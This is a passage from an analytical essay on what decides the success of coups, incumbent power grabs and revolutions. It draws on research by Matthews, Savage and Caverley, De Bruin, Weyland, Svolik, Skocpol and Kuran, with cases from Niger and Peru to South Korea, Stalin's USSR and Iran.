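Combining the estimates gives a rough idea of how much a guard lowers a coup's chance of success. Without a guard, the chance is 0.56 × 84% plus 0.44 × 25%, or about 58%. With one, it is 0.28 × 84% plus 0.72 × 25%, or about 42%. This assumes that guards affect the outcome only by preventing capture, and that capture has the full effect Matthews estimates, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

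The estimates for guards also leave out coups in which the guard took part, and those can be the most dangerous. ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023) describes how General Tchiani, the head of Niger's presidential guard, detained President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023. Bazoum lived inside the guard's base. He had cut the guard from 2,000 men to about 700 and reportedly planned to force Tchiani out within days.

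Matthews uses leadership by a general as a stand-in for the quality of the plan. That is reasonable in a study of guards, but the measure mixes competence with position. Skill probably explains some of the remaining variation among coups with similar leaders and defences, but the data can't separate it from luck.

### Officers who trained in America

Foreign training is a more direct test, because it is supposed to make officers better at their work. *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (Savage and Caverley, 2017) covers 189 countries from 1970 to 2009. Savage and Caverley counted the officers each country sent through International Military Education and Training, an American programme whose courses last from a few weeks to a year. In some tests they also included a later counter-terrorism programme.

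Soldiers launched or backed a coup attempt in 2.7% of the country-years without such training and 5.3% of those with it. The difference remained after Savage and Caverley adjusted for wealth, regime type, time since the last coup and other factors. The predicted risk was roughly twice as high for a country near the top quarter for training as for one near the bottom quarter. In *Europe is training military forces in weak states*, Savage estimates that training raises the risk from 1% to 2% a year on average.

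The yearly probability of a successful coup also rose by about 0.8 percentage points, an increase of around 150%, which implies a rise from roughly 0.5% to 1.3%. If the yearly probability of an attempt rose from 1% to 2%, the share of attempts that succeeded went from a little over half to about two-thirds. These figures come from separate models, so they do not establish that trained officers succeed more often once they act. The increase in attempts is more certain, and it fits the earlier example in which able plotters attacked firmer governments.

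Besides technique, the training gives officers prestige, trust and useful contacts, according to War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback*. Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led the 2012 coup in Mali, wore a US Marine Corps pin that set him apart from other officers. People called the 2008 coup in Guinea "the German coup" because its leaders had trained in Germany and spoke German to one another. A government may also hesitate to punish officers who are hard to replace and valued by a powerful ally. Some of these advantages have more to do with an officer's position than with skill.

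The programme's choice of officers can't by itself explain why their countries have more coups. The programme looks for leadership potential, and ambitious officers presumably want to go, so it may select people who would have been dangerous anyway. But those officers would have been in the army even without the training. Savage and Caverley add that an army doesn't get more training places because it has more talented officers.

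A more serious problem is that the United States may send more training to countries where the army is already powerful or the government is already in trouble. Savage and Caverley reply that the United States often suspends training after a coup, which should make trained countries look less prone to coups. Rulers who fear their officers may also refuse to send them for training. Saddam Hussein, for example, accepted advanced foreign weapons but would not let soldiers go abroad to train on them.

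Two further results support Savage and Caverley. Other American military aid had no clear effect on coups, perhaps because a ruler can use the money it frees to protect himself but can't take back what an officer has learned. Training also had no clear effect on coups without military backing, which should have become more common if the government had weakened generally.

Both results could still reflect differences in these countries' relationships with Washington. Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024) presents Casey's argument that Western military aid created the conditions for coups during the Cold War. If American support tended to build armies that did not depend on the ruler, training could partly be a sign of that independence. Savage and Caverley's data also show how many officers were trained in each country's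 military, but not whether those officers led the coups.

### The price of rival forces

De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) finds that counterbalancing the army with rival forces makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. Her later book draws on a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, which researchers can use to study both failed and successful protection against coups.

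Rival forces do not always resist a coup. In the Dominican Republic in 1965, the National Police were supposed to balance the army, but when army rebels seized the president, some police officers joined them and others took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowds. Matthews finds no clear relationship between the number of rival forces and a coup's success after allowing for whether the plotters captured the leader. A guard placed to protect the leader may therefore do more to stop a coup than several forces elsewhere.

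Counterbalancing can also provoke coup attempts. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) explains that soldiers may resent the new forces and plot against the ruler who created them. The Strategy Bridge reports that attempts were more common in the year after a ruler created a new force, mainly when it was a popular militia or an intelligence service. De Bruin found no clear increase after rulers created presidential guards or militarised police.

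Suppose a country has a 4% yearly risk of a coup attempt and half of attempts succeed, so the ruler has a 2% yearly risk of losing power. If a new militia cuts the success rate to 35% but raises the risk of an attempt to 6%, the risk of losing power becomes 2.1%, and the ruler is no safer. More attempts could also mean more bloodshed, since De Bruin finds that armed forces that rival the army make a coup more likely to grow into a civil war.

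She acknowledges that the extra attempts may instead be due to the danger that led rulers to create the new forces. Gutmann, who worked on the earlier test of 66 predictors, doubts that counterbalancing does much to prevent coups, but it may still defeat some attempts even if it doesn't deter them.

A ruler may do best to divide the armed forces when soldiers are least able to resist. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) builds on earlier findings that timing is essential and examines how a failed coup affects counterbalancing in autocracies. Turkey's government removed the gendarmerie, a rural police force with military weapons, from the general staff's control only after the 2016 coup attempt, when it had already arrested thousands of people.

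### Recruits and secrets

Every plot needs enough people to overcome its opponents, but each new member might reveal it. Hale calls this a fundamental problem for plotters and thinks the 2016 plotters failed on both counts. Their network was large enough to include the pilot who informed on them, yet too small to take its main targets.

Suppose a plot has *n* recruits, and each has an independent 1% chance of giving it away. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^*n*. Suppose also that a plot that stays secret has an *n*/(*n* + 100) chance of being strong enough to win. This formula is invented, but it has the right general shape because each extra person helps less as the group grows. The last column shows the result if better discipline halves the risk of betrayal.

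| Recruits | Nobody talks | Strong enough | Chance of success | With half the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 17% | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 55% | 38% | 21% | 28% |
| 200 | 13% | 67% | 9% | 24% |

At a 1% risk, the group of 200 does worse than the group of 20, although it is far stronger. Discipline nearly triples the large group's chance of success but barely helps the small group, which is too weak to win even if it keeps its secret.

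High rank can help keep a plot secret, as discipline does, but with less effort. Suppose a general can field the same force by confiding in only ten people and giving everyone else orders. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 90%, and the chance of success is 60%, compared with 9% for plotters who must recruit all 200 people themselves. Senior officers may therefore look more disciplined than junior ones simply because they need to trust fewer people.

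That advantage lasts only as long as subordinates obey. The conscripts in 2016 apparently thought they were on a training exercise. When they faced unarmed crowds, many fired into the air and some handed over their weapons.

In real plots, betrayals are not independent, because one arrest can expose a whole network, and they do not always stop the plot. Turkish intelligence broke into an encrypted messaging service that Gülen's followers used and had identified nearly 40,000 of them by May 2016, including 600 military personnel, but it had no clear information about a coup. When a pilot came forward on the day of the attempt, intelligence officers questioned him at length because they had heard many false alarms. The general staff then grounded military flights and ordered tanks to stay put, but it did not know when or where the plotters would strike, and they kidnapped its chief that evening.

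## What decides whether a leader in office can become an autocrat?

Leaders in office already have much of what an outside plotter lacks, so the outcome depends largely on the obstacles they face. Elected leaders have destroyed democracies mostly where institutions were weak and a crisis or an oil boom made the leader very popular. Dictators have escaped their allies' control most easily when those allies were divided. Skill helps in both cases, especially in timing and in keeping opponents apart, but it has rarely been enough when conditions were unfavorable to the leader.

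### The advantage of holding office

In a December 2024 Asia Times article, John Chin and Joe Wright count 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups, so the odds of success were at least four times as high. The success rate is close to the 76% for coups led by elite officers, as we would expect if position matters a lot. Some of the advantage may be a selection effect, because leaders in office can often wait for a good moment.

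Self-coups are only the sudden kind of power grab. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) lists 147 self-coups in democracies and dictatorships between 1950 and 2022, and separates them from gradual takeovers. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) includes both kinds, and records 495 occasions between 1918 and 2019 on which a leader expanded his own power, for example by closing parliament or avoiding a term limit. Baturo and Tolstrup argue that researchers should study democracies and dictatorships together, because a leader such as Hugo Chávez of Venezuela can start in one and end in the other.

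Only 279 leaders carried out those 495 takeovers, so many of them must have carried out more than one. But a list of takeovers can't show how many leaders wanted more power and failed to get it.

Kurt Weyland, a political scientist at the University of Texas, addresses this by tracking what became of populist governments. He defines populists as leaders who rule through a direct personal bond with a large and mostly unorganised following. In *Why Democracy Survives Populism*, Weyland (2024) finds that seven of forty populist governments in Latin America and Europe from 1985 to 2020 led to authoritarian rule. That rate, 17.5%, is far below the success rate of self-coups.

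The two figures measure different things. Weyland's forty include leaders who never openly attempted to seize power, and a self-coup can achieve its immediate aim, such as closing a court, without turning the country into an autocracy. Chin and Wright also leave out changes that follow legal procedure, such as the 2017 court ruling that let President Evo Morales of Bolivia run again. Most of Weyland's seven relied heavily on new laws and constitutions, and only Alberto Fujimori of Peru used troops to close the legislature.

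### Weak institutions and a lucky crisis

Weyland argues in *Populism's Threat to Democracy* (2020) that a populist can destroy a democracy only if its institutions are weak and something largely outside his control gives him overwhelming support. This can be a windfall from oil and gas or a severe crisis that he can solve. *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat* (Weyland, 2024) describes three combinations of conditions that have been fatal to democracy.

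| Weakness of the institutions | Opportunity | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| A parliamentary majority can easily change the rules by law | Economic crisis before the leader took office | Orbán (Hungary), Erdoğan (Turkey) |
| Presidents can break the rules and get away with it | Economic and security crises together | Fujimori (Peru), Bukele (El Salvador) |
| High instability, such as presidents forced out early | Oil and gas windfall | Chávez (Venezuela), Morales (Bolivia), Correa (Ecuador) |

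Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in 1990, the year after inflation reached 3,400%. The Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla army, was fighting the state in a war that killed 69,000 people. In April 1992 he used the army to close Congress and the courts, saying that only a president with unrestricted power could deal with both emergencies. Between 80% and 85% of Peruvians approved. He then introduced a new constitution that let him run again.

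Weyland compares Fujimori with presidents who faced one such crisis. Carlos Menem stopped hyperinflation in Argentina, and Álvaro Uribe fought large guerrilla armies successfully in Colombia. Both were popular and wanted another term, but neither could get it. Fernando Collor of Brazil failed to stop hyperinflation, and Congress impeached him.

Collor's failure shows that the leader's ability matters even in Weyland's account. Peru and Brazil both had hyperinflation, but only Fujimori brought it under control, so whether a crisis is "resolvable" depends partly on who tries to resolve it. The theory also doesn't quite fit the timing in Peru. The police caught the Shining Path's leader in September 1992, five months after Fujimori closed Congress, so Peruvians had backed him before he had solved the second crisis.

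Chávez's career helps separate the effect of holding office from the effect of skill. In February 1992, as a lieutenant colonel, he led a failed coup and went to prison. Voters elected him president in 1998. The next year he overrode legal prohibitions to summon an assembly to rewrite the constitution, and this time he succeeded. He had gained political experience, but the larger change was that he now held the presidency and had won millions of votes.

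Luck then helped keep Hugo Chávez in office. In 2003 he seemed likely to lose a referendum on removing him. He delayed it for months while oil prices rose sharply, spent the extra revenue on social programmes, and won in 2004. The delay was clever, but it would have helped him little if oil prices had fallen.

Ecuador is a useful check because its presidents could not set the world price of oil. Lucio Gutiérrez, who won office in 2002 with an appeal modelled on Chávez's, governed just before the boom. He cut spending, lost his support and was forced out in 2005. Rafael Correa governed during the boom and concentrated power. After the price collapsed in 2014, protests spread and Correa decided not to run in 2017. Their political success followed the oil price closely, although they also differed in other ways, including ability.

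Jorge Serrano of Guatemala copied Fujimori's method in May 1993, closing Congress and the highest courts. Judges, protesters and eventually the army turned against him, and he was out of office in about a week. Guatemala's institutions were at least as weak as Peru's by Weyland's measure, but Serrano had no comparable emergency to justify this and no surge of public support. His failure counts against Malaparte's view that seizing a state is mainly a matter of technique, since the same method had worked in Peru a year earlier.

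### What Weyland may have missed

Weyland's 2020 comparison covers 30 populist governments, all in countries whose institutions he classes as weak in at least one way. Weak institutions therefore can't explain why six of these democracies died and 24 survived. For evidence that strong institutions protect a democracy, Weyland looks outside this group to the United States and to the older democracies of north-western Europe, which survived the rise of fascism between the world wars.

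Within the thirty cases, the crisis or windfall fully explains who succeeded. All six leaders who had the right combination did, and nobody else did. But Weyland worked out the combinations from the same cases, so a good fit was likely. Fujimori was the only example of the second combination. Bukele, whom Weyland added later, provides some independent support for that combination, although Weyland describes El Salvador's double crisis as less drastic.

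Some of the coding is also debatable. Weyland counts an economic crisis if output falls by more than 5% in a year or prices rise by more than 50% in a month. He records no economic crisis for either of Greece's populist prime ministers, George Papandreou and Alexis Tsipras, although Greek output fell by around a tenth in 2011 and by about a quarter over the whole slump. That is defensible if only the economy just before each man took office counts, because output fell by less than 5% in 2009 and grew slightly in 2014. With a longer window, Greece would be a case where democracy survived despite easily changed rules and a severe crisis, and the fit would no longer be perfect.

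Edgell, in a review of Weyland's 2024 book, points out that populists can fail in several ways even when both conditions are present, which leaves room for skill. In Gultasli's interview *Professor Kurt Weyland*, Weyland says that eight to ten of the about thirty populist leaders he examined fell quickly after they made policy mistakes and antagonised elites, who took the chance to remove them. His example of inexperience is Pedro Castillo of Peru, who tried to dissolve Congress in December 2022 and lost office the same day.

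Another objection is that Weyland's yes-or-no outcome can miss slow erosion. He reports that in other studies populists substantially damaged democracy in about a third of cases and destroyed it in about a quarter. If a leader captures the courts but loses the next election, Weyland counts democracy as having survived, even if the courts take years to recover. He replies that widely used ratings, such as those of the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, rely on subjective judgements that may be biased. His own classification also requires judgement, though he publishes its rules.

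López and Luna (2021) argue in *Assessing the Risk of Democratic Reversal in the United States* that Weyland concentrates on institutions and neglects broader structural conditions. Weyland disputed this in *Why US Democracy Trumps Populism*, but he later told Gultasli he had come to think that the nature of a society, including its wealth and education, matters more than its parties. This brings him somewhat closer to his critics, although he still thinks American democracy will survive.

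Events since 2020 give mixed support to Weyland's theory. He wrote that year that American institutions made it "virtually unthinkable" that anyone would attempt to break the rules and force through a constitutional overhaul. Within a year Donald Trump had tried to overturn his election defeat, an effort that Chin and Wright class as an attempted self-coup. It failed, as Weyland's theory would predict, but he had underestimated the chance that a president would try. Trump's return to office in January 2025 is a further test of the theory. In El Salvador, Bukele won a second consecutive term in 2024 despite a constitutional ban, and his allies in the legislature abolished presidential term limits the following year.

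Weyland also told Gultasli that Argentina's new president, Javier Milei, might fall within one or two years. Two years later Milei was still in office, and his party had won the midterm elections. The forecast was about Milei's survival in office, not Argentina's democracy, but it shows how hard it is to apply even a careful comparison to one leader.

### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea is outside the regions Weyland studied, so it is a fairer test of his argument than the cases he used to build it. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, after a long conflict with the opposition parties that controlled the National Assembly. He had the legal powers of a commander-in-chief. According to GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, he had also put former pupils of his high school in key posts in the army, police and intelligence services. Planning for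 martial law had begun by March.

Soldiers took the election commission's buildings without much trouble but reached the National Assembly late. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast himself live on the way there and called on citizens to defend it. Crowds confronted the soldiers while members got inside. All 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. Yoon gave in six hours after his declaration. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

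Better planning could have changed the outcome that night. Lifting martial law takes 151 votes in the 300-member Assembly, so the motion would have failed if the soldiers had kept just 40 of those 190 members out. According to GIGA, a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. The judges who later convicted Yoon seem to have had a similar opinion of his planning, since they treated its lack of precision as a reason for a lighter sentence (fnnews, 2026).

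Blocking one vote would not have made Yoon a dictator. He had won the presidency by less than one percentage point and had no crisis or windfall to make him popular. He also acted without first getting the support of his party's leaders, which Chin and Wright say was very unusual. Some soldiers refused orders or deliberately moved slowly. To stay in power, he would have needed the rest to use force against crowds and elected politicians, possibly for weeks, and nobody knows whether they would have done it.

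Yoon had apparently tried to improve those conditions. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court ruled that he had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a reaction and create grounds for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). North Korea did not give him the emergency he wanted. Weyland argues that populists can dramatise a crisis but can't invent one, and Yoon's failure fits that argument. But this is only one case, and a more violent North Korean response might have created the crisis.

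In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, which AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) calls a poorly planned power grab. Prosecutors again asked for the death penalty on appeal (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026), and the ruling is due on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). On 4 December the High Court cut his sentence in the drone case from 30 years to 23. A separate seven-year sentence became final in July, when the Supreme Court upheld it (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

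### How a dictator escapes his allies

A dictator usually depends on a small group of allies who could remove him. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), he reports that insiders overthrew about two-thirds of them, many times more than popular uprisings did.

Svolik uses a mathematical model to explain how some dictators free themselves from this threat. The ruler and his allies agree to share power, but no independent court can enforce the agreement, so it depends on the allies' threat to rebel. The ruler can try to take a little more than his share, perhaps by giving a friend command of an important regiment. His allies can't be sure why he chose the friend, who may be the best officer. Rebellion is dangerous, so they may accept the appointment. The ruler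 is then slightly stronger, and any later rebellion is slightly less likely to succeed.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows where this leads. Suppose the allies' share of power is worth 100 to them. If the ruler is cheating and they do nothing, they will be left with 40. A successful rebellion secures the full 100, and a failed one leaves them with nothing. Let *p* be the chance that a rebellion succeeds and *h* the probability, in the allies' eyes, that the ruler is cheating. Rebelling is worth 100*p* on average, and doing nothing is worth 40*h* + 100(1 − *h*), or 100 − 60*h*. They should rebel only if:

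*h* > (1 − *p*) / 0.6

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | How sure the allies must be that he is cheating |
|---|---|
| 80% | More than 33% |
| 70% | More than 50% |
| 60% | More than 67% |
| 50% | More than 83% |
| 40% or less | Not worth rebelling even if certain |

At the start, a fairly weak suspicion that the ruler is grabbing power is enough to make rebellion worthwhile for his allies. If each grab that goes unpunished lowers the chance of a successful rebellion by ten percentage points, the ruler is safe after four. By then his allies may know exactly what he has done, but a rebellion is too likely to fail to be worth the risk. Svolik calls a ruler whose allies can still threaten him a contested autocrat, and one who has passed this point an established autocrat.

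Skill matters because an able ruler can make his power grabs look innocent. Suppose each grab has a 30% chance of setting off a rebellion if the ruler is careless, but only 10% if he is careful. If a failed rebellion leaves the ruler free to carry on, the chances of becoming an established autocrat are as follows.

| Where the ruler starts | Careless ruler | Careful ruler |
|---|---|---|
| A rebellion would succeed 80% of the time | 42% | 76% |
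| A rebellion would succeed 60% of the time | 70% | 89% |

Here a careless ruler in a strong position does almost as well as a careful ruler in a weak one. Someone who knew only that both had become dictators could not tell which was the better schemer. A failed rebellion may also help the ruler more than these numbers indicate, by giving him an excuse for a purge. Weyland notes that Erdoğan stepped up his attack on Turkey's democracy with mass arrests after the failed coup of 2016.

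Svolik thinks councils and committees can help a dictator's allies restrain him, somewhat as parliaments constrained certain European monarchs. Regular meetings let the allies see what the ruler is doing, so they are less likely to rebel over a false suspicion or miss a real attempt to take more power. If he stops calling meetings, that is also a warning. But a committee can restrain him only while its members are strong enough to remove him.

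### Dividing the allies

The calculation so far treats the allies as one person. In practice, each ally has to guess whether the others will join a rebellion, which is the same coordination problem officers face in a coup. *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), a study of dictatorships since the Second World War by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, examines what happens when the allies don't trust one another.

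Suppose a new dictator can stay in power with the support of either of two factions. If the factions bargain together, they can insist that he share power with both. If they are rivals, each accepts less because it fears he will make a deal with the other. He can then exclude one faction, use what he saves to build up his own forces, and turn on the faction that helped him.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz measured how personal each dictator's rule was, using signs such as whether he controlled the security services and high appointments himself. They found that dictators concentrated less power where the group that took over had been united and disciplined beforehand. The divisions they point to existed before the takeover, so the dictator's later scheming can't have created them. But something else, such as a state too weak to have a disciplined army or party, could have caused both the divisions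 and the personal rule.

Unity among those who share power only delays some rulers. In Chile, the commanders of the army, navy, air force and police governed as a junta after the 1973 coup. Baturo and Tolstrup's *Personalism and Executive Takeovers* dates the start of personal rule to 1978. That July, General Augusto Pinochet, the army commander, dismissed the air force's Gustavo Leigh, his main rival in the junta, and the other two members went along. Pinochet already commanded by far the largest force, so his success can be explained without assuming much cunning.

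### Stalin's office and Stalin's ability

The Bolsheviks were a disciplined party before they took power, so on this theory they should have been hard for one man to dominate. Stalin took most of a decade to do so. He became general secretary of the Communist Party in April 1922, a month before Lenin's first stroke. The post put him in charge of the office that assigned party officials to jobs across the country.

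The usual explanation of Stalin's rise is that his influence over party appointments gave him the votes. His office helped to choose provincial party secretaries, who had a large say in which delegates went to the party congress. The delegates elected the Central Committee, which chose the party's top leaders, including Stalin. The historian Robert Daniels called this a circular flow of power. At the congress of December 1925, Stalin's side defeated Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, two of the party's most senior leaders, by 559 votes to 65.

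Control of appointments explains that vote well, but it doesn't fully explain how Stalin got to that point. Nikolai Krestinsky ran the same office from 1919 to 1921 and also sat on the Politburo, the party's highest committee, yet he lost both positions. The comparison is imperfect because Krestinsky served under a healthy Lenin. Stalin's rivals also had patronage. Zinoviev controlled the party in Leningrad, and Kamenev had a base in Moscow.

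The historian James Harris, who worked in the party's archives, doubts that Stalin could have used appointments to build a loyal personal following. Stalin's staff had far too many posts to fill and often knew little about the candidates. Harris argues that provincial secretaries supported Stalin because he protected them from local challengers. The opposition was calling for more democracy in the party, which would have helped those challengers. If Harris is right, Stalin's position allowed him to offer protection, but he still had to understand what the secretaries wanted.

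Stalin's ability shows most clearly in the order in which he dealt with his rivals. Zinoviev and Kamenev feared Trotsky, the most famous of the leaders after Lenin, and joined Stalin against him. In 1924 they helped Stalin keep his post after the Central Committee's senior members heard a letter in which the dying Lenin had called for his removal. Once Trotsky was weaker, Stalin turned on Zinoviev and Kamenev with the help of Nikolai Bukharin. By the end of 1929 he had defeated Bukharin too. He had a majority at each stage, and he offered to resign more than once, which made him look less dangerous than he was.

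Stalin's rivals made this much easier. Any two of the main groups could probably have stopped him in 1923 or 1924, but they distrusted each other more than him. Trotsky had notes from Lenin attacking Stalin's conduct in Georgia but chose not to use them at the congress of April 1923. In terms of Svolik's model, Stalin's allies had a very clear warning while a rebellion could still succeed but didn't act.

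Joseph Stalin, Nikita Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev had very different personalities, but all three reached the top by running the Soviet party machine, so the office must explain a good deal of their success. Khrushchev took it over in 1953, after Stalin's death, and like Stalin he defeated better-placed rivals. When most of the top leadership tried to remove him in 1957, he appealed to the Central Committee, which was full of provincial secretaries, and won. Brezhnev took the same post in 1964 and gradually became the dominant leader too.

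However, only Stalin made himself impossible to remove. Khrushchev's colleagues dismissed him at a meeting in 1964, without violence. Stalin may have been more able, or just more ruthless, which is a difference in aims as much as in skill. Soviet leaders may also have learned from his rule what happens when nobody stops a general secretary in time. On this evidence, Stalin's position probably made him the favourite to succeed Lenin, while his personal qualities did more to turn that position into a personal dictatorship.

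### Kershaw's propositions as a check

In *Personality and Power* (2022), his book on twelve European leaders, Ian Kershaw suggests that individuals have the most room to shape events during or just after a great upheaval, when the old structures have broken down. He also proposes that the way a leader takes power and the first phase of his rule strongly affect how much personal power he ends up with. In Kershaw's view, a leader also depends on support from the people just below him, and democracy limits him more than any other system does.

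These propositions fit most of the cases here. Fujimori and Stalin both rose amid great disorder, and Yoon failed in a settled democracy without his party's support. Svolik's model also implies that the first phase is important, because a ruler is weakest before his early power grabs have succeeded.

Kershaw adds that single-minded leaders with tactical skill tend to stand out and attract followers. This is harder to check because all twelve of his leaders reached the top, and equally determined and skilful people may have failed and left little trace. Studying only winners can also hide how much they owed to luck, as Francisco Franco's rise in Spain shows. General José Sanjurjo, the intended head of the 1936 military revolt, died in a plane crash three days after it began. The following June, another crash killed General Emilio Mola, who had organised the revolt and was by then Franco's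 main remaining rival.

Mussolini and Hitler, two of Kershaw's other leaders, show how much it matters whether a dictator leaves his allies a way to act together against him. In July 1943, with Italy losing the war, the Fascist Grand Council voted against Benito Mussolini, who had ruled for more than twenty years. The king dismissed him the next day and had him arrested. Hitler's speeches had helped him build a larger following than Mussolini's, but he had also made himself head of state in 1934. No German council had the authority to vote against him, so the officers who wanted to remove him in July 1944 had to try to kill him with a bomb.

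## Do revolutions need exceptional leaders?

Crowds brought down the Russian monarchy in February 1917 with nobody in overall charge, although we might expect revolutionaries to depend more on skill because they start without the offices that helped Stalin and Fujimori. Leaders seem to matter most once a state is already failing, because they can then influence who takes power. There is much less evidence that even a very able leader can make a state fail.

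### When the state breaks down

In her 1976 article *France, Russia, China*, the American sociologist Theda Skocpol set out a structural account of the great revolutions. She studied only social revolutions, in which revolts from below help to transform both the state and society. In France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and China between 1911 and 1949, three things came together: the central administration and the army stopped working, peasants rebelled across the country, and political movements from the margins of the elite competed for power.

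Peasants in such countries nearly always had grievances, so grievances can't explain the timing of revolutions. Skocpol argues that the breakdown of the state explains it, and quotes another writer's remark that "not oppression, but weakness, breeds revolution". In her view the weakness came mainly from competition with richer or better-organised foreign powers.

France's breakdown began with a shortage of money, and the elite's resistance to reform opened the way to a revolution that few of its members wanted. The crown had fought in every general European war of the eighteenth century, and after it helped the Americans win independence it could no longer borrow enough. It needed to tax the privileged, but the *parlements*, courts whose wealthy judges the king could not dismiss, blocked the reforms. When ministers tried to override the courts in 1787 and 1788, army officers, nearly all privileged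 themselves, were unwilling to put down the protests.

Skocpol tests her account by comparing 1917 with Russia's failed revolution of 1905, when many of the same groups made similar demands. The tsar's government survived in 1905 because the army still obeyed it. She grants that the government skilfully bought time with concessions that it later largely withdrew. But the war it had just lost to Japan was short and distant, and peace let troops come home. In 1917 Russia was still fighting Germany, and the garrisons in its cities were full of war-weary new recruits.

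Skocpol says organised revolutionaries could have a great effect only after such a breakdown, and the effect was not always the one they intended. This resembles the model in which success needs both skill and the right setting.

Her evidence that armies matter is good, but three successes and a handful of failures are too few to isolate a single cause. Her account also leaves little room for choice. She explains the French officers' reluctance by their class interests, though each officer still had to decide what to do. She also points out that Russia's officials were notoriously corrupt and inefficient, yet freed the serfs. That shows mediocre officials can carry out a major reform, but not that an abler French king would have failed.

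### Iran in 1979

The Iranian revolution fits Skocpol's account badly. The shah had not lost a war, he had oil money and an army of about 700,000, and peasants played little part in his fall. The army gave way only after the crowds appeared. In 1982 Skocpol accepted that a mass movement had deliberately made this revolution, and she attributed the movement's strength partly to Iran's religious networks.

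*Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) argues that would-be organisers in countries rich in oil and gas expect to lose, which should lead them to start fewer campaigns. It also cites the sociologist Charles Kurzman, who found that Iranians rose up because their beliefs about what was possible had changed, even though objective conditions did not favour success.

Almost nobody foresaw the Iranian Revolution. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) reports that a CIA study in September 1977 found Iran to be an island of stability. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would manage to suppress the unrest. That December, a month before the shah fled, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

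### A row of ten people

The economist Timur Kuran explains surprise revolutions by distinguishing what people privately want from what they say in public. Many people hide their dislike of a government while the opposition looks weak, which makes the opposition look even weaker.

Let *x* be how strongly someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of the public he expects to support it openly. He sides with the opposition if:

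*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

*F* and *f* are the social rewards for supporting the opposition and the government, and each grows with the number of people on that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest. His possible effect on the outcome doesn't appear, because one ordinary person's effect is tiny. As *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so most people would switch at some level of *S*.

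The University of Rochester's *COU 4*, a teaching exercise based on Kuran's later work, simplifies this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before he will join. Suppose ten people have the thresholds below.

| | Thresholds | Protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| After one person changes | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |

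In the first row, one person protests whatever the others do. Everyone else needs at least two protesters, so nobody joins. In the second row, someone who needed two now needs only one. He joins, the two of them bring out a third, the three bring out a fourth, and so on until nine people are protesting. The last person never joins because he needs more than nine protesters, and there are only nine others.

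The average threshold fell only from 4.7 to 4.6, so even a perfect survey of the average mood would show almost no difference between a population that produces a lone protester and one that produces an uprising.

A leader can also persuade the wrong people. If a gifted speaker lowered the thresholds of the seven most cautious people by one each, there would still be one protester. If he lowered the threshold of just one of the two people who need two others, there would be nine. A leader who can't see the thresholds and persuades one of the nine at random has a 22% chance of picking one of those two. If he can persuade three, his chance of reaching at least one of them is 58%. Skill helps a lot here, but the same speaker would achieve nothing if most of the crowd needed four others before joining.

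The Tunisian uprising of 2010 began with an act that nobody planned as a revolution. Mohamed Bouazizi, a vegetable seller humiliated by the police, set himself on fire and triggered protests across the Arab world (Project Syndicate, *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*). Nine months earlier, another street vendor, Abdesslem Trimech, had burned himself to death in Monastir, and no uprising followed. Kuran and Romero (2019) argue in *The Logic of Revolutions* that revolutions are usually unforeseeable because much of what leads people to join a protest can't be observed. If so, even a very able planner could not reliably choose an act that would start one.

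This argument has two limits. Slantchev and Matush (2019) point out that some people did foresee the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe, which Kuran also treats as surprises. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) find that a little randomness in how individuals behave can make a crowd more predictable. In the first row above, suppose each of the nine people at home has a 5% chance each day of protesting anyway. Any one of them would start the cascade, so the chance of an uprising is 37% on the first day and 96% within a week. Nobody could predict the exact day or the trigger, but a careful observer could see that the situation was unlikely to last.

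### What Khomeini could do

According to Kuran, leaders can show people how widespread the hidden discontent is, change what people privately want, and make it more rewarding or safer to join the opposition. He thinks Khomeini was brilliant at changing what people wanted, because he persuaded the devout, the poor and even Marxists that an Islamic government would serve them. Khomeini also told his followers to appeal to soldiers' hearts rather than attack them, and used strikes and demonstrations to make the shah's fall look certain. Officers in a coup face the same problem of expectations, but with far fewer people than the millions involved in a revolution.

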